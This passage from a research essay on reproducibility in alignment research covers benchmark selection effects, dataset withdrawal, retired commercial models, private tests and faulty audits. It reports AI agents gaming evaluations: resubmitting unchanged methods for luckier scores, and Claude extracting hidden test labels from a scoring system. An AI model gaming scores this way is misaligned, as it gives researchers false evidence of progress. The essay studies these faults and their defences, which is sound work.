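Agents can make rapid progress only on failures that a program can score, so their effort doesn't go to problems without an automatic benchmark, however serious, or to qualities that benchmarks don't measure, such as how easily users can check an answer. The choice of which artifacts to score automatically could therefore affect which alignment problems researchers solve first.

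Agents also do years' worth of selection on a benchmark in a couple of days. They tried about 150 methods or more for most of the failures. On a benchmark with 200 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If 150 methods were equally good and their errors were independent, the top scorer would appear about nine points better than it was. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods they reported came from cheating.

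The agents' ideas were also narrow. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a well-known paper. Automated researchers could try far more variations than human researchers and still explore fewer approaches.

Held-out testing is easy to drop as models get larger. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But those figures come from the Petri audit that Sonnet 5 was optimizing against, so results from a different audit would have been more convincing.

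### Versions, corrections and withdrawn datasets

Even a well-chosen test gives confusing results if researchers use different data under the same name, as they do with HH-RLHF. A version number and a list of changes would prevent most of this confusion with little effort. Corrections take more work because scores from before and after a correction may not be comparable, so someone has to rerun the important baselines. Biderman and colleagues did this when EleutherAI replaced the Pythia models, and the old versions remain available for checking earlier results.

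Dataset makers sometimes withdraw a dataset because it is faulty or harmful. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) examined six cases, mostly image collections, and found that withdrawal often failed to stop people from using the data. Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face photographs, in April 2019 and gave no reason on its website. Someone uploaded a copy elsewhere within two months, and researchers went on to use the data in hundreds of papers.

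Luccioni and colleagues propose that the makers of a dataset publish a report when they withdraw it. The report would explain:

- why they are withdrawing the dataset
- how they will restrict access, and which datasets built from it are also affected
- how users can appeal
- when the withdrawal takes effect
- who can still use the data afterward, for example to audit models trained on it
- what conferences should require of authors who used it

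They would also give every dataset an identifier that stays the same when its web address changes, and list withdrawals in one central place. Research they cite found that only about 3% of computer vision datasets had such identifiers.

Nobody has tested whether the proposal would get researchers to stop using withdrawn data. Its most useful part for alignment is probably the list of derived datasets, because many safety datasets take content from earlier ones. Continued access for auditors is also important, because if the makers delete every copy of a faulty dataset, nobody can find out how much the fault affected earlier results.

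### When a commercial model disappears

Researchers can't save a copy of a model that runs only on a company's servers. Some of AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators used Davinci003, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, so nobody can run the original set again. According to *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), the data and code from a study by Johnson and Obradovich are still available, but the researchers can no longer send the prompts to the model.

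Within a month, a provider withdrew four of the eight model variants that paper had tested. One was the 12B version of Gemma 3. Google has released its weights, so a reviewer with the right hardware could still run it, which isn't possible with Davinci003.

AlpacaEval 2 is also at risk because its default judge is GPT-4 Turbo, which *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) lists as planned for retirement on October 23, 2026. If OpenAI kept to that date, researchers can no longer score new models the same way as the old ones. UltraFeedback is less vulnerable because its GPT-4 labels already exist, but nobody will be able to add more from the same annotator once GPT-4 is retired.

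Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34.3% had used at least one that was no longer available by June 2026. For 1,348 papers, none of the closed models they used were still available. Some papers may have used the lost model only for a minor comparison, so these figures don't measure how many conclusions are in doubt. Only 14% of mentions specified a model version, so the exact versions are also uncertain.

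A model can be retired before a paper that uses it is published. Wolfrath and colleagues found that 57 of 172 biomedical papers using Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

Dong and colleagues recommend that authors record the exact model version and plan for its retirement. Authors can publish the model's raw outputs, report results for an open model that could replace it, or state that exact replication will be impossible. Saved outputs are easy to provide and let others check the scoring, but they can't show how the model would have answered a new question. An open model can answer new questions, but it needs suitable hardware and may behave differently from the original. Before a judge model is retired, researchers can at least have it and its successor score the same answers, as the developers of OneDayAgent did.

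Developers could help by keeping old models. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models and of those with significant internal use. The promise lasts at least as long as the company exists, according to the wording Häggström quotes in *On model weight preservation*.

Keeping the weights makes later replication possible, but researchers still need access. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* explains that Anthropic normally ends public access to a model when it retires it. Claude Opus 3 is an exception. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026, but paying users can still talk to it, and others can request access. However, a chat website is a poor way to rerun thousands of prompts with fixed settings.

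In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models limits research. It retires them anyway because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. A company can't always guarantee access either. Dong and colleagues note that the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026.

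### Private and regularly renewed tests

Preserving a test makes old results easier to check but also gives developers more time to train on it, deliberately or not. *Benchmarking Is Broken* (Cheng, Wohnig and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS position paper, proposes a system called PeerBench to prevent this. Models would take the test in a sealed environment, and the organizers would regularly replace questions with others from a larger bank and publish material only after a delay.

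PeerBench is a proposal, so there is no evidence yet that it works as a whole. But there is good evidence that new questions can expose misleading gains. For example, the 2025 AIME questions cast doubt on Qwen's gains from random rewards.

The main drawback is the loss of openness. Argilla could find UltraFeedback's scoring errors because the data were public, but errors in a secret test may go unnoticed until the organizers publish the questions. This matters because safety benchmarks seem to contain many errors. Replacing questions also makes scores from different years harder to compare, because the new questions may be easier or harder, as with the rebuilt versions of ImageNet. Organizers can correct for this by running older models on the new questions, but only if those models still exist.

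Even when test answers are hidden, developers may be able to work them out if they can submit as often as they like. In an earlier experiment with automated researchers, Anthropic found that Claude had extracted hidden test labels from a remote scoring system. This is simple in principle, because if an agent changes one answer and its score rises, the new answer is correct. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed such tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

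Cheng and colleagues want private tests to supplement open benchmarks, not replace them. This seems sensible. Researchers could develop methods on open data that anyone can inspect, and use a private test sparingly to check the final claim.

### Audits have faults of their own

When a test is private, outsiders have to rely more on other people's audits of it. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, show how easily these can go wrong. They audited five safety benchmarks using two 7B models. Their method was to edit the test questions and see whether the scores changed. Relabeling the answer options should make no difference, for example, while a change in the meaning of a question often should. They found five kinds of fault in their own audit:

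- **Edits that did nothing.** On TruthfulQA and BBQ, a test of social bias, the scoring program never read the relabeled options. The model received the original question each time, so the benchmarks looked more stable than the audit had shown them to be.
- **Unreadable answers.** On TruthfulQA, the program could interpret only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong.
- **Incorrect scoring.** A score of 99% on CrowS-Pairs looked like near-perfect fairness. The program had counted the stereotyped sentence as correct, so the model almost always preferred stereotypes.
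- **Wrong error bars.** The analysis treated the original and edited versions of a question as unrelated, which made the uncertainty estimates unreliable.
- **Ambiguous results.** On BBQ, a fair model should give the same answer when the demographic group changes. An unchanged score could therefore mean that the model was fair or that the test wasn't working.

The researchers introduced another scoring error while fixing the first. Their new program looked for two possible answers among the model's 50 most likely next tokens, but it usually found neither and used a default instead. The results looked plausible, and the researchers noticed the error only when they inspected the underlying probabilities.

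Li and colleagues recommend that auditors publish a log of every fault, including how they found it and how much fixing it changed the results. This takes some time but no new data. Li and colleagues' evidence comes from a single audit, so it shows that these faults can occur but not how common they are.

### When a second artifact is worth its cost

A general claim about a method needs to be tested on a second artifact because it also covers models or data that the researcher didn't test. Examples include claims that a new training method beats DPO, that ensembles prevent overoptimization, or that a tool can find hidden goals. In the earlier calculation with 20 studies, adding a second artifact reduced the typical error more than any number of extra studies on the first. Once a researcher has a few runs, testing a different artifact is usually a better use of the budget than doing more runs.

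A demonstration that an effect can occur may not need a second artifact. Many open models failed to show emergent misalignment consistently, which should change researchers' estimates of how common it is, but GPT-4o had still become misaligned. Such a demonstration does need controls and repeated runs, because the effect may otherwise be an accident of the experiment.

The second artifact should replace whatever is most likely to have produced the result. Several training seeds help rule out luck, several gold evaluators help rule out one evaluator's errors, and tests across model families help rule out effects specific to one family. For a new preference method trained on UltraFeedback and tested on AlpacaEval, a different judge is a good first choice because it can score the answers the researcher already has. Changing the preference dataset takes more work because it requires retraining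 the models.

Claims of safety need particular care because they are often more general than they sound. One example is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but a successful test on one model is weak evidence that the safeguard will work on others. A researcher who can't test on a second artifact can still publish a narrower claim and name the model, data and judge it applies to.
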